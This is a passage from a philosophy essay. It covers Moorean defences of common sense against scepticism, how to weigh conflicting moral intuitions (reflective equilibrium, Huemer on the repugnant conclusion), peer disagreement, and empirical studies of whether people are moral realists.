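The other assumption, that P is independent of the premises, describes only someone who hasn't noticed the conflict. Two claims that can't both be true can't have probabilities that add up to more than 1, as 0.99 and 0.857 do. Someone who had already partly noticed the conflict would have thought the premises less likely if P were true, so the argument should move them less.

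### A prediction is not a policy

Predicting that the next argument against P will have a flaw is different from adopting a policy of rejecting every such argument, whatever its premises turn out to be. Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, describes someone who tosses a coin many times, comes to know that it is fair, and reasons that any evidence of bias must be misleading. When the coin then lands heads on a very long run of tosses, they ignore the run because they have already decided that such evidence is misleading.

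People who know a coin is fair clearly shouldn't use that knowledge to dismiss a long run of heads. Following Gilbert Harman, Kelly explains that the run destroys their knowledge that the coin is fair, so they can no longer rely on it. But dismissing evidence isn't always dogmatic. Kelly's family often gets post for a Frederick Jacobs, which would give a passer-by some evidence that Jacobs lives there. Kelly can dismiss this evidence because he knows who lives in his house, and the letters don't destroy that knowledge.

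So a Moorean can reasonably expect the next sceptical argument to fail, as earlier ones have, but they can't know in advance that it will be like the letters rather than the run of heads.

### More certain in what sense?

Moore's comparison also depends on what "more certain" means. In *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, Rinard considers three readings, one of which is that the more certain claim could be the one that seems more worthy of belief before anyone has thought hard about it. But at first it seems obvious that there are more positive whole numbers than even ones, and much less obvious that two collections are the same size whenever their members can be paired off. Pairing 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on uses up both collections, so the two claims conflict. Mathematicians keep the pairing principle and give up the claim that seemed obvious.

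The comparison could instead be about how things seem after careful reflection. Then a sceptic who still finds the sceptical premises more plausible than common sense after such reflection ought to accept scepticism. Or the comparison could mean that common sense is *in fact* more worthy of belief, but this only restates what the Moorean was supposed to show.

A person's confidence can't settle the matter either. McPherson objects that a rule of believing whatever one feels most confident about would justify wishful thinking. Thomas Kelly had raised similar doubts in his 2005 paper *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision*. He proposed that people should keep the common-sense claim if that is more reasonable than keeping all the sceptic's premises. He called this rule "close to trivial", and it helps little without an account of what makes one choice more reasonable than the other.

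To fill the gap, Kelly looked at how philosophers treat counterexamples. A single case can refute a general principle. In 1963, for example, Edmund Gettier used cases much like the stopped clock to persuade most philosophers that knowledge isn't just justified true belief. So judgments about cases must carry substantial weight against principles. The sceptic relies on a general principle about knowledge or evidence, and anyone who accepts it must give up countless judgments about cases, such as "I know that this is a table". If one case can outweigh a principle, thousands should. Kelly concluded that the sceptic's argument could succeed only if judgments about cases had almost no weight, and then no counterexample could ever refute a principle.

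Rinard replies that a person can make the same mistake about many cases. Whenever a gambler sees a fair coin land heads several times in a row, he thinks that tails is now more likely. If he then learns that each toss is independent of the others, and understands why, he should keep this one principle and give up all those judgments.

Her other example is a man who has never thought about philosophy. He thinks he is justified in being *certain* that there is a book on the table and that the sun will rise tomorrow. A philosopher points out that a demon could be deceiving him, and he accepts that nobody is justified in being certain of something unless they can rule out every way it could be false. Most epistemologists think he should stop claiming certainty in all these cases. The sceptic asks people to stop claiming knowledge in the same way.

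Rinard's examples show that many cases don't always outweigh one principle. A thousand judgments produced by one confusion are little better as evidence than a single judgment, just as a hundred people looking at the Müller-Lyer lines add little to the first person's report. But the sceptic still needs a reason to think that people are confused about knowledge. The sceptic has no test for his principle comparable to counting tosses, which the gambler can use to check his.

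### Can science do what philosophy can't?

Many philosophers who defend common sense against other philosophers let scientists overrule it. William Lycan, whom Rinard quotes, says that science can correct common sense but metaphysics and philosophical intuition "can only throw spitballs". He thinks no purely philosophical premise has as strong a claim to our belief as everyday convictions like Moore's.

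Kelly explains that a scientific theory can become credible by making a surprising prediction that comes true, which a philosophical theory usually can't do. When a philosopher draws an absurd conclusion from plausible premises, people can stop accepting the premises once they see where they lead. Suppose someone gives a scientific theory only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and it predicts a result that would have a 1 in 100,000 chance if the theory were false. If the result occurs, the odds on the theory go from 999 to 1 against to about 100 to 1 in favor.

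In France in 1818, Siméon Poisson worked out that if Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light was right, there should be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc. He thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Some metaphysicians hold that there are no chairs, only particles arranged in the shape of chairs. But as Kelly remarks, we couldn't confirm this by looking and finding the chairs missing.

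Rinard replies that scientists also rely on philosophical premises when they overturn common sense. Her main example is Einstein's special theory of relativity. People ordinarily think there is a plain fact about whether Joe's piano recital and Sarah's baseball game happened at the same time. According to special relativity, the answer depends on a *reference frame*, roughly the state of motion from which someone measures times and distances, and no frame is more correct than the others. The effect is too small to notice in daily life. If two events 1,000 kilometres apart are simultaneous for someone on the ground, they are about a billionth of a second apart for a passenger travelling along the line between them at 300 kilometres an hour.

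But another theory fits the observations equally well. On the *neo-Lorentzian* view, named after the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz, one frame gives the true answer about which events happen at the same time. Moving clocks slow down and moving objects shrink in exactly the way that prevents anyone from finding out which frame it is, so no experiment could decide between the two theories. Rinard bases the following argument on this.

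1. Anyone who gives up absolute simultaneity because of special relativity must have a reason to prefer it to the neo-Lorentzian view.
2. Observations can't provide that reason. The usual one is that special relativity is simpler and that simpler theories deserve more credence, which is a philosophical claim.
3. If absolute simultaneity were more worthy of belief than this claim about simplicity, a reasonable person would give up the claim and accept the neo-Lorentzian view.
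4. So those who accept special relativity for the usual reason are committed to thinking that a philosophical claim outweighs a piece of common sense.
5. If one philosophical claim can do this, an argument made up entirely of such claims could do it too.

Successful predictions helped special relativity replace older physics, but they supported the neo-Lorentzian view equally well, so Kelly's account of prediction can't explain the choice between the two. Rinard thinks this pattern is common in science. For example, even after Bradley discovered aberration, a follower of Tycho could have explained it without saying that the Earth moves, but the explanation would have been worse.

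#### Objections to the argument from relativity

One could try to argue for special relativity without appealing to simplicity, by saying, "These are the data; if these are the data, special relativity is true; so it is true." Rinard answers that someone who knows about the neo-Lorentzian view needs a reason to accept the second premise. Whatever feature they think favours special relativity, they are relying on the philosophical claim that theories with that feature deserve more credence.

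Scientists also have a record of success that philosophers lack, such as building bridges that stay up, and this is a reason to trust their assumptions. Rinard asks the reader to imagine that the first scientist had all the evidence for special relativity and preferred the theory for its simplicity. That scientist would surely have been justified, although science had no record yet. This is persuasive if preferring simple theories is reasonable from the start, but someone who thinks people learned to value simplicity by seeing it work could deny that the scientist was justified.

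Most people who accept special relativity have never heard of the neo-Lorentzian view and trust their teachers. Rinard needs only one person who could reasonably accept the theory after weighing it against that view. Those who trust their teachers also assume that testimony is a good source of belief, which is itself a philosophical claim.

Perhaps simplicity carries weight because scientists agree about it, while philosophers disagree about their premises. Rinard replies that a lone scientist could have accepted special relativity without knowing anyone else's opinion, and could have kept to it even if most colleagues had found it ridiculous. Some epistemologists think widespread disagreement should have shaken that scientist. But few Mooreans would want to accept what follows from that view, which is that only disagreement stops philosophy from overturning common sense, and that a philosopher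 working alone could reasonably overturn it.

The most serious objection is that absolute simultaneity was never as certain as "I have hands". Rinard concedes that this is a good point but suggests that relativity does conflict with very ordinary beliefs, such as that she and a friend are brushing their teeth at the same time. Her main answer is that evidence could overturn even the belief that one has hands. Suppose doctors can make a cure for cancer from real human hands, and someone agrees to donate theirs. Surgeons will replace them with perfect copies while the donor is asleep. The donor wakes up with hands that look and feel just as before, as a reliable source said they would. The donor should believe that the hands are fake. In believing this, they assume that their evidence supports it better than the hypothesis that the doctors lied and never operated.

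This shows that the belief about hands can be challenged. But the donor has been told about an operation, and a philosopher relying on reflection alone has no comparable evidence. The assumption that the doctors are honest is also an ordinary one, and the sceptic's premises aren't necessarily as strong just because they are also about evidence.

#### How much does the precedent prove?

Rinard says that an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise. It is often weaker, because every doubtful premise adds another chance of error. Three philosophical premises can each be more probable than a common-sense claim but jointly less probable than it, as in the case where P started at 0.90. Three independent premises would each need a probability of 0.999 to lower P from 0.99 to about 0.23. Rinard's precedent shows that philosophy *could* overturn common sense, but only with unusually secure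 premises.

She also suggests that the sceptic has such a premise. It seems to her at least as obvious that appearances are neutral between having hands and being a brain in a vat as that simpler theories are better. But a preference for simplicity also helps the sceptic's opponents. If simplicity is a reason to prefer one of two theories that predict the same observations, perhaps it is also a reason to believe we have hands, since the vat theory requires a scientist, a machine and an elaborate deception. A person could then agree that appearances are neutral and still have a reason to believe they have hands. Rinard doesn't accept scepticism either. She argues elsewhere that it would lead people to distrust all complex arguments, including the one that made them sceptics.

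### Common sense as a starting point

Guillon bases his defence of common sense on the fact that everyone who starts doing philosophy already has beliefs. He holds that a person needs a reason to change a belief but not to keep it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared the belief in free will to a "right of ancient possession" in law, which stands until someone overturns it.

The rule is useful against some arguments. Suppose a critic says that everyone should be neutral about free will because nobody can prove that people have it or that they lack it. According to Guillon, a person who already believes in free will can answer that the critic has given them no reason to stop. Becoming neutral would be a change of view, and it needs a reason like any other change.

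A person's starting beliefs may be terrible, but Guillon replies that his rule doesn't assume they are good. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought poorly of where people's beliefs come from, but accepted a similar rule because he wanted each change of belief to be an improvement. Guillon also accepts that people from different societies start with different beliefs, and that the rule protects all of these beliefs. It therefore protects a belief in astrology as much as a belief in tables, until there is a reason against it.

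This protection is weak, since it disappears once there is any good argument against the belief. Guillon therefore adds a version of Moore's comparison, in which a person whose beliefs conflict should abandon the least certain one. Someone who is extremely certain of a belief is then very unlikely to meet an argument that makes dropping it reasonable, though Guillon doesn't rule this out.

His rule seems to need an amendment, which is to compare P with all the premises taken together rather than with each one separately. When P started at 0.90 and each premise at 0.95, P was the least certain, so a person following the rule would drop P and keep the premises. But P ended with a probability of 0.56, while the chance that all three premises were true was only about 0.38. Even with the amendment, the rule is only as reliable as the person's judgments of certainty.

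### What makes a certainty hard to dislodge?

McPherson argues that indirect evidence could explain the force of Moore's argument, if feeling certain isn't enough. He argues that people often have indirect evidence about which of two claims is better supported. For example, if two friends split a restaurant bill and get different totals, they may both accept the figure of the one who is better at arithmetic, without finding the other's mistake. Feeling certain can also be indirect evidence, because a sensible person's confidence tends to match the quality of their evidence.

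He lists four other signs that a claim is well supported:

- People who haven't studied philosophy agree about it.
- Giving it up would force people to revise many different kinds of belief.
- It fits with trusted ways of finding things out, such as everyday observation and science.
- Nobody has a credible debunking explanation of why people believe it.

"I have hands" does well by these standards. Few people deny it, and the sceptic's reasons for doubting it would also undermine science and most of our beliefs about the world. The brain-in-a-vat hypothesis isn't a credible debunking explanation, because nobody has any evidence for it.

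McPherson compares this with someone who hears that a brick is mostly empty space, raps it with their knuckles and says physics must be wrong. They may feel as sure that the brick is solid as Moore did that his pencil existed, and before modern physics almost everyone would have agreed with them. But they only have to change their beliefs about solidity, and scientists have good evidence for the theory. Their mistake is also easy to explain, because people confuse being solid with having no visible holes.

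How much people would have to revise is the least convincing item on the list. In an example of Rinard's, a villager who has never left home spends many evenings listening to a stranger called Alice describe her travels. Then Bert, a friend with an excellent record of spotting liars, says that Alice made it all up. The villager would have to give up everything they believe about the outside world, but they should still trust Bert. All those beliefs depend on Alice's honesty, so they are no evidence that she is honest.

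Having a large number of beliefs on one side makes them harder for an argument to overturn only when they have support from different sources. Kelly argues that beliefs about ordinary objects do, because people form them in many different ways and about many different subjects, so he thinks a theory on which there are no tables conflicts with a large and varied body of evidence. McPherson gives this evidence less weight, because nearly everything people believe about tables could be kept as a belief about particles arranged in the shape of tables. Seeing a table, or bumping into one in the dark, would be the same experience whether or not the particles made up a table. The variety of the evidence makes it much more likely that something is there, but it doesn't show that the particles make up a further object.

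A certainty is hard to dislodge, then, when it has good support that the rival theory can't explain equally well. Kelly admits that a prejudice can feel exactly like knowledge, so feeling certain can't show which of the two someone has. The feeling is some evidence in people whose confidence usually follows their evidence, but it adds little once they can examine that evidence directly. People can also feel certain of more than their evidence supports. For example, rapping a brick gives excellent evidence that it will hurt if it lands on someone's foot, but almost none about how much empty space is inside it. McPherson doubts that moral claims, however certain some of them feel, have the kind of support that protects the belief that hands exist.

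## What should give way when intuitions conflict?

In many moral disputes neither side has measurements to appeal to, and people can only weigh one intuition against another. Peter Singer's example of the shallow pond leads to a conflict of this kind. Someone on the way to give a lecture sees a small child drowning, and could save the child at the cost of muddy clothes and a missed lecture. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, lists three claims that most people find plausible:

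1. It would be seriously wrong to leave the child in the pond.
2. It is not seriously wrong to refuse to donate to famine relief.
3. How conspicuous someone's suffering is makes no difference to whether one must help them.

The philosopher Peter Unger argued that people judge the pond and the famine differently because one need is more conspicuous than the other. If he is right, the three claims are in tension. Singer and Unger give up the second. Someone else could give up the first or the third, and a sceptic would suspend judgment.

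### Reflective equilibrium

The standard method for settling such conflicts is *reflective equilibrium*, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgments about particular cases and looks for general principles that roughly fit them. Where a principle conflicts with a judgment, the person revises whichever seems less credible, and continues until the principles and judgments agree.

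Huemer's version, in *Ethical Intuitionism*, starts from whatever seems true, about both cases and general rules. The aim is a consistent set of beliefs that keeps as many of these claims as possible, giving more weight to the more plausible ones.

Suppose someone gives the three claims above plausibility scores of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.7. Dropping the second keeps 1.65 points, more than dropping the third (1.55) or the first (1.3). But a person who had already given away most of their income would still have to save the child, so by the same comparison they would have to keep donating until they had almost nothing left. Suppose the claim that morality does not demand this scores 0.8. Dropping it along with the second claim still keeps 1.65 points, but dropping only the third now keeps 2.35, so adding one claim has changed which to drop. It is also unclear whether the two claims about donating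 should count separately, since both may come from a wish to keep one's money.

Critics often complain that this method only makes a person's prejudices consistent. Fanselow (2011) points out that it uses moral intuitions without explaining why they deserve any credence. Sharon Street, whom Huemer quotes, compares moral reflection to sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools. If most of people's starting judgments are wrong, testing them against one another will not bring anyone closer to the truth.

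One reply is that nobody has a better method. Ronzoni and Valentini argue that moral theories which claim to do without intuitions either rest on doubtful metaphysics or covertly rely on intuitions. Rival methods may therefore have the same problem, but that doesn't solve it.

Huemer's more ambitious reply is that even if only a third of our moral intuitions were accurate, the accurate ones might stand out because they fit together. In his analogy, six witnesses see a getaway car, and a detective interviews them separately. Two report the plate X78 41A, and the other four report four different plates. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can be confident that the plate was X78 41A. There are about 2.2 billion possible plates of six letters and digits and 15 pairs of witnesses, so the probability that two witnesses would hit on the same wrong plate by chance is about one in 145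 million.

Comparing intuitions to independent witnesses overstates how much their agreement shows. Moral questions often have only two answers, permissible or wrong, so mistaken people will often agree by chance. People who grew up in the same society are also more like witnesses who talked to each other before the interviews. The rules of a caste system, for example, can fit together very well because they have a common source. Coherence is good evidence only when the intuitions would not have agreed if they were mistaken.

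Huemer's second reply is stronger. Evidence from psychology or history can undercut a moral intuition without appealing to another one, for example by showing that upbringing alone explains someone's horror at a practice. By 2008 Huemer thought that weighing intuitions only by their number and strength was too simple, and that people should first ask which are likely to be biased.

### The repugnant conclusion

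In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit described a conflict that is particularly hard to resolve. Plausible principles imply that for any world full of very happy people, a world with a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit could not accept this and named it the *repugnant conclusion*. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) accepts it. Huemer uses a number to represent how well a life goes, with anything above zero worth living, and compares three worlds.

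| World | People and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million at 101, and 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

1. A+ is better than A. The original million people are each slightly better off, and the newcomers have lives worth living. Huemer calls the principle behind this step *benign addition*.
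2. Z is better than A+. The same people exist in both, but in Z the total and the average are higher and everyone is equally well off.
3. If Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. This follows if "better than" is *transitive*, as "taller than" is.

The argument works no matter how low welfare in Z is. If each life there were worth only 0.01, a population of more than 10 billion would have a higher total welfare than A, and the same steps would show that it was better.

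Huemer defends the first step by asking what the people involved would want for themselves. The original million would prefer A+, and the newcomers would rather have lives worth living than not exist. Anyone who rejects the second step would have to think that equality itself makes a world worse, which almost nobody believes.

He supports transitivity with an argument about four unrelated goods, P, Q, R and S. Suppose P is better than Q, Q is better than R, R is better than S, and S is better than P. Having P and R should then be better than having Q and S, because P beats Q and R beats S. But having Q and S should also be better than having P and R, because Q beats R and S beats P. Each pair would be better than the other, which is impossible.

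#### Why Huemer gives up the intuition

Most people still feel that A is better than Z. Huemer thinks several biases could produce this feeling. People may imagine living in each world and prefer A for that reason, although the question is which world is better overall. They may also find it hard to tell a life just above zero from one just below it, and so picture Z as a world of misery.

The other biases concern numbers. A million and a billion feel much the same, and people underestimate how small amounts build up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. The value of Z is supposed to come from the size of its population. If people can't grasp that size, Z would seem worse to them whether or not it was, so their impression is weak evidence that Z is worse.

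Huemer also has an argument that does not involve such large numbers. A couple with two children ask a friend whether to have a third. The child would have a good life, but the parents would be slightly worse off, and the friend says it would be better not to. They have a daughter, Sally, anyway, and everything goes as expected. Twenty years later, at dinner with the family, the friend says it would have been better if Sally had never been born. The first remark sounds reasonable and the second outrageous, but the friend is making the same claim both times. Huemer trusts the later reaction. If he is right, adding a good life can make up for a small loss to people who already exist, which is a step towards preferring Z.

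He considers five things when deciding whether to revise an intuition: whether it conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions, whether a bias could explain it, whether there are several independent arguments against it, whether it lacks support beyond itself, and whether the opposite view has a simple explanation. He thinks all five count against the intuition about A and Z. His simple explanation for the opposite view is that lives worth living are good, so more of them are better.

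#### Why others keep it

Anyone who keeps the intuition has to reject a premise, and rejecting any of them causes problems. One way to reject benign addition is to rank worlds by average welfare. But if a million people each have a welfare of 100, adding one miserable person at −10 hardly changes the average, while adding a million people at 1 lowers it to about 50. The average view therefore implies that adding the miserable person would be better.

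Another theory that rejects benign addition sets a critical level, say 10, and counts any life below it as making the world worse. A slightly good life at 3 then counts as −7, and a life of torment at −100 counts as −110. A world of 16 million such slightly good lives is therefore worse than a world of a million such lives of torment. Huemer thinks this is much harder to believe than the repugnant conclusion.

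Parfit's own solution, which he called perfectionism, was that losing one of the best things in life makes the world worse even if the change brings people a great net benefit. His example was losing Mozart's music and keeping Haydn's. This conflicts with the second step, and Parfit admitted that it sometimes seemed crazy to him. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin reject transitivity instead. They describe a series of pleasures that starts with a year of ecstasy, each slightly weaker than the one before but twice as long. Each seems better than the one before, but millions of years of barely noticeable pleasure do not seem better than the year of ecstasy.

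*Repugnant conclusions* (Spears and Budolfson, 2021) shows that many theories that supposedly avoid the repugnant conclusion imply something just as repugnant when part of the population is unaffected by the choice. For example, suppose a billion people already exist with welfare of 0. Adding a million people at 100 would raise the average to about 0.10, but adding 200 million people at 1 would raise it to about 0.17. So even the average view prefers adding the 200 million lives barely worth living.

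This weakens the case for giving up a premise just to avoid the conclusion. But the premises are also open to doubt. Benign addition may seem obvious because people picture a few contented newcomers rather than 99 million people whose lives are barely worth living. A person can also be fairly sure of each premise without being sure that all three are true. Huemer has good reasons to distrust the intuition about A and Z, so it is reasonable to lean towards his view without being confident in it. The three premises and the claim that A is better than Z can't all be true, so at least one claim that seems obvious to many careful people is false.

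### Which intuitions does Huemer discount?

*Revisionary Intuitionism* turns this kind of suspicion into general rules. Huemer recommends relying on a large body of intuitions that fit together rather than on any single one. He discounts intuitions that are specific to one culture or that favour its practices over those of other cultures. He also distrusts intuitions that favour behaviour that would have helped our ancestors reproduce, or that favour the person who has them.

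How general an intuition is also matters. Intuitions about particular cases, such as the child in the pond, tend to involve strong feelings, and culture and evolution are more likely to have shaped them than intuitions about very abstract principles. But people often accept an abstract principle after thinking only of typical examples. The principle that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first sounds right until people consider two assassins, Lefty and Righty, who fire at the same man. Lefty's bullet arrives first and kills him, but if Lefty had not fired, Righty's bullet would have killed him. Huemer thinks that intermediate principles, such as "adultery is wrong", have both weaknesses, since they stir up feelings and cover cases that people overlook.

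Huemer has most confidence in *formal* intuitions, such as transitivity, which limit how judgments can fit together without implying that anything is good or bad. People call an apparent counterexample to transitivity a paradox, but when they are given one to the principle about causes, they simply drop the principle. He takes this difference as a sign that they understand why transitivity must hold.

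He expects these rules to change ordinary morality considerably. Sexual morality is his clearest case, because people's feelings about it are strong and their opinions vary between cultures. One survey he cites lists 1,045 societies with at least occasional polygamy and 186 with only monogamy. He concludes that most traditional prohibitions on what consenting adults do are probably prejudices.

A more surprising revision concerns harming one person to help others. Most people think a driver rushing two patients to hospital must not run over a child in the road, even if both patients will otherwise die. Huemer asks whether a rule against such harm is consistent with formal principles. A test case involves two actions that affect only Ann and Ben.

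| Action | Effect on Ann | Effect on Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First action | −1 | +2 |
| Second action | +2 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

If each action does the forbidden kind of harm, each is wrong. But doing both leaves Ann and Ben better off, so doing both seems permissible. This conflicts with one of Huemer's formal principles, that if two actions are each wrong, it is wrong to do both.

The principle is less secure than it looks. Suppose that either of two drugs would poison a patient if given alone, but together they cure the patient. A doctor would be wrong to give just one of them but right to give both. Huemer also states a more careful version, on which doing both is wrong if the first action is wrong and the second is wrong *given that one does the first*. The drugs are no counterexample to this version, since after giving the first the doctor ought to give the second. But someone who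 opposes harming one person to help others can similarly reply that the second action is permissible once the first makes up for the harm to Ben. Huemer mentions this reply and leaves the question open. So formal intuitions can also come from thinking about too few cases.

#### Are the sorting rules intuitions too?

The reasons for giving up an intuition partly depend on other intuitions. Singer and Unger criticise common reactions to famine, but Huemer observes that their criticism relies on the intuition that distance and conspicuousness don't matter. Huemer's own rules for distrusting intuitions rest partly on claims that researchers can test, such as whether an opinion varies between cultures. But deciding that the variation is a reason for distrust takes a further judgment. Similarly, most parents believe they have special duties to their children, and natural selection would probably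 have favoured that belief whether or not it was true. A defender of these duties could say that evolution happened to give parents a true belief. To treat the belief's evolutionary origin as a reason for distrust, Huemer needs the principle that people should not count on such luck.

People who disagree about family duties can all accept this principle, because it is about evidence. Relying on it therefore doesn't assume that either side of their dispute is right. The rule against intuitions that favour oneself is less neutral. An ethical egoist, who thinks that each person ought to pursue their own interests, could object that the rule assumes morality is impartial.

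Huemer's preference for abstract intuitions also needs more evidence than he gives. He says that many philosophers' abstract intuitions favour judging actions purely by their consequences, while ordinary judgments about cases do not. An intuition held mainly by philosophers may not be widely shared, which is one of his own tests. The experiments on philosophers gave only mixed evidence that their general principles are steadier than their reactions to cases.

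### When other people's intuitions differ

One person's intuition can also conflict with another's. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century moral philosopher, thought that disagreement should reduce a person to "a state of neutrality" if they have no more reason to suspect the other person of error than themselves.

Probability gives this some support. Suppose two people each judge a certain kind of moral question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. An act seems wrong to the first and permissible to the second. The first person's intuition multiplies the odds that the act is wrong by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the second person's multiplies them by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. These cancel out, so both people should return to the confidence they had before either intuition.

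Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, resists Sidgwick's principle. He considers *epistemic peers*, people who know the same evidence and arguments and are equally intelligent, careful and unbiased. Kelly thinks a peer's disagreement is not in itself a reason for someone who has examined the evidence thoroughly to change their mind. They can conclude that the peer has misjudged the evidence this time without claiming to be the better judge in general, just as one of two equally skilled chess players can win a particular game. Which peer is reasonable usually depends on which one has judged the evidence correctly.

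Kelly adds that it can be an accident whether anybody disagrees. A tyrant might have killed all the dissenters, but that would not weaken their arguments. Experts in our world are divided over a certain puzzle, and Kelly imagines another world where the arguments are the same but everyone who has studied the puzzle happens to accept the same solution. A student who has studied all the arguments should not reach a different conclusion just because she lives in that world.

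This is convincing if the student knows that the agreement is an accident. Normally people don't know that, and if able judges have found an argument unpersuasive, that is some evidence that it has a flaw. Kelly's reply is also of limited use for clashes of intuition, because he sets aside beliefs that are rational without resting on supporting reasons and suspects that they need different treatment. If an act simply seems wrong to one person and permissible to another, they may have no further evidence to misjudge.

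#### Should people trust their own intuitions more?

In *The moral evil demons*, Wedgwood (2010) argues that people may trust their own intuitions without evidence that they are reliable, but need not extend the same trust to other people's. The demons of the title are influences, such as culture or upbringing, that could mislead people without their noticing. Wedgwood treats the two kinds of intuition differently because a person can form a belief directly from their own present intuition, but can only learn that someone else has an intuition and draw an inference from that. He accepts that disagreement can make it rational to lower one's confidence, but denies that it always requires giving up the belief.

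*Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* (Mogensen, 2016) gives an example of one person whose intuitions conflict. A philosopher reads a difficult trolley case, and it seems to him that diverting the trolley is permissible. He goes out for a cigarette, reads the case again just as carefully, and now diverting it seems wrong. He should surely suspend judgment, unless he has a reason to think that one reading was better than the other. But if only present intuitions deserved special trust, he could go with the second one.

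One case supports Wedgwood. If someone learned that they would later find it admirable for police to torture suspects, they would conclude that their moral sense was going to get worse, and they would not become less sure that torture is wrong. Mogensen replies that this person, unlike the philosopher with the cigarette, has an independent reason to suspect their future self, because they know a great deal about their present state of mind and nothing about what will change it.

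Mogensen thinks that if a person's past intuitions count as much as their present ones, there is no good reason to treat other people's differently. He concludes that people whose intuitions clash should suspend judgment unless they have other support for their view or an independent reason to think the other person is mistaken. This seems right for anyone who has asked how much weight an intuition deserves, because that depends on how often such intuitions are wrong, not on whose they are. Wedgwood's point about directly forming beliefs applies mainly to people who have not asked this question.

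#### Can two people share a seeming?

Jackson thinks that disagreement creates a problem for the view that seemings are evidence at all. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Two people can disagree about a claim while sharing all the evidence that bears on it.
2. If they disagree, some things seem true to one of them that don't seem true to the other. Either the disputed claim itself seems true to only one of them, or their reasons for it go back to different seemings.
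3. If seemings are evidence, each of them therefore has evidence that the other lacks.
4. So if seemings are evidence, people who disagree could hardly ever share all their evidence.

The exception is a person who reasons badly from the same seemings, but Jackson thinks it would be strange if that were the only way to disagree on shared evidence. She considers the objection that people who know they disagree do share evidence, because learning that someone has evidence for a claim is itself some evidence for it. She answers that this is like hearing a distant report of an event instead of seeing it, so the two people's evidence still differs.

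Her main support for the first premise is that philosophers who debate disagreement take it for granted, even if only for ideal cases. That is a fairly weak reason to reject the view that seemings are evidence, because those philosophers may have been wrong to assume that clashes of intuition fit their ideal. Mogensen accepts that if intuitions are evidence, people whose intuitions clash don't share all their evidence. This is normal in perception, where two people in different parts of a theatre see different things.

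The two people can both know that an act seems wrong to one of them and permissible to the other. If they also know how reliable each of them is, they can work out how far to change their minds. They may find it hard to convey how strong or clear an intuition was, but this matters only if stronger or clearer intuitions of that kind are more often right.

Huemer says that most philosophers reject the repugnant conclusion, so he must decide how much their intuitions should count against his view. If nobody can imagine a hundred million lives, these intuitions may all be wrong for the same reason, so the number of people who share them adds little evidence. He has more reason to worry about critics who still doubt benign addition or transitivity after thinking carefully about it.

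## Should the appearance of objective value be given up too?

When people think about torture, it seems wrong to them, and to some it also seems that torture would still be wrong if everybody approved of it. Only the second impression supports *moral realism*, the view that some things are good, bad, right or wrong independently of anyone's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates objectivity with a diamond, which consists of carbon whatever people think, but is worth $1,000 only because they value it that highly. Realists think the wrongness of torture, like the diamond's composition, doesn't depend on what people think.

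Anti-realists disagree about what to say instead. Subjectivists think torture is wrong because of the attitudes of individuals or cultures, much as the diamond has its price because of the attitudes of buyers. Non-cognitivists think someone who calls torture wrong is expressing disapproval, not stating a fact. Error theorists think the person is trying to state an objective fact, but that there are no such facts, so what they say isn't true. Someone who gives up objective value can therefore still believe that torture is wrong, unless they also accept that "wrong" can only mean "objectively wrong".

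### Does morality seem objective to most people?

Philosophers on both sides have usually assumed that value does appear objective. Goodwin and Darley examined this assumption in three experiments in *The psychology of meta-ethics* (2008). They gave people statements, such as the claim that anonymously donating much of one's income is morally good, and asked whether each was true, false, or "an opinion or attitude". They also asked people about someone who disagreed with them, and counted the answer that this person was surely mistaken as a sign of objectivism. Beebe reports that people treated ethical statements as more objective than statements about taste or convention, and almost as objective as scientific ones, though answers varied considerably between people and issues.

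Subjectivists could also have given many of the answers that were counted as objectivist. Someone who thinks that a culture's opinions make moral claims true will call some of those claims true, and will say that a dissenter from the same culture is mistaken. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to avoid this problem by explaining the main theories and checking that people had understood them. In one task, they asked whether moral facts are more like discoveries, divine commandments, inventions or illusions. In another, they described two people who disagree about a moral question, and used follow-up questions to find out whether it mattered that the two came from different cultures.

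Pölzler and Wright recruited 172 people, some online and some at an American college, and excluded 55 who rushed or failed the checks. The other 117 gave anti-realist answers to 77 per cent of the questions about morality in general and 89 per cent of those about particular statements, such as that men who violently punish their children are cruel. Half were consistently anti-realist and none consistently realist. Most of the anti-realist answers were subjectivist, and fewer than one in ten fit error theory. When Pölzler and Wright rescored the disagreements about particular statements the older way, ignoring the follow-up questions, the share of realist answers rose from 11 to 40 per cent, so earlier researchers had probably overestimated how many people are realists.

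This study also has weaknesses. Most tasks offered four anti-realist options but only two realist ones, and none of the statements concerned murder or rape. In *Folk moral objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) found high rates of objectivism about harmful actions that people saw as unjust. But the surveys in *Moral progress, knowledge and error* suggest that most people do not believe in objective moral progress or objective moral mistakes. According to Moss et al. (2025), research suggests that people treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative, and disagree about which are which.

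Researchers may not always have measured objectivity, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that many studies seem to test instead whether people think moral truths are the same for everyone. Someone who believed that the universe assigns different duties to different castes, regardless of what anyone thinks, would be a realist but would deny that everyone has the same duties.

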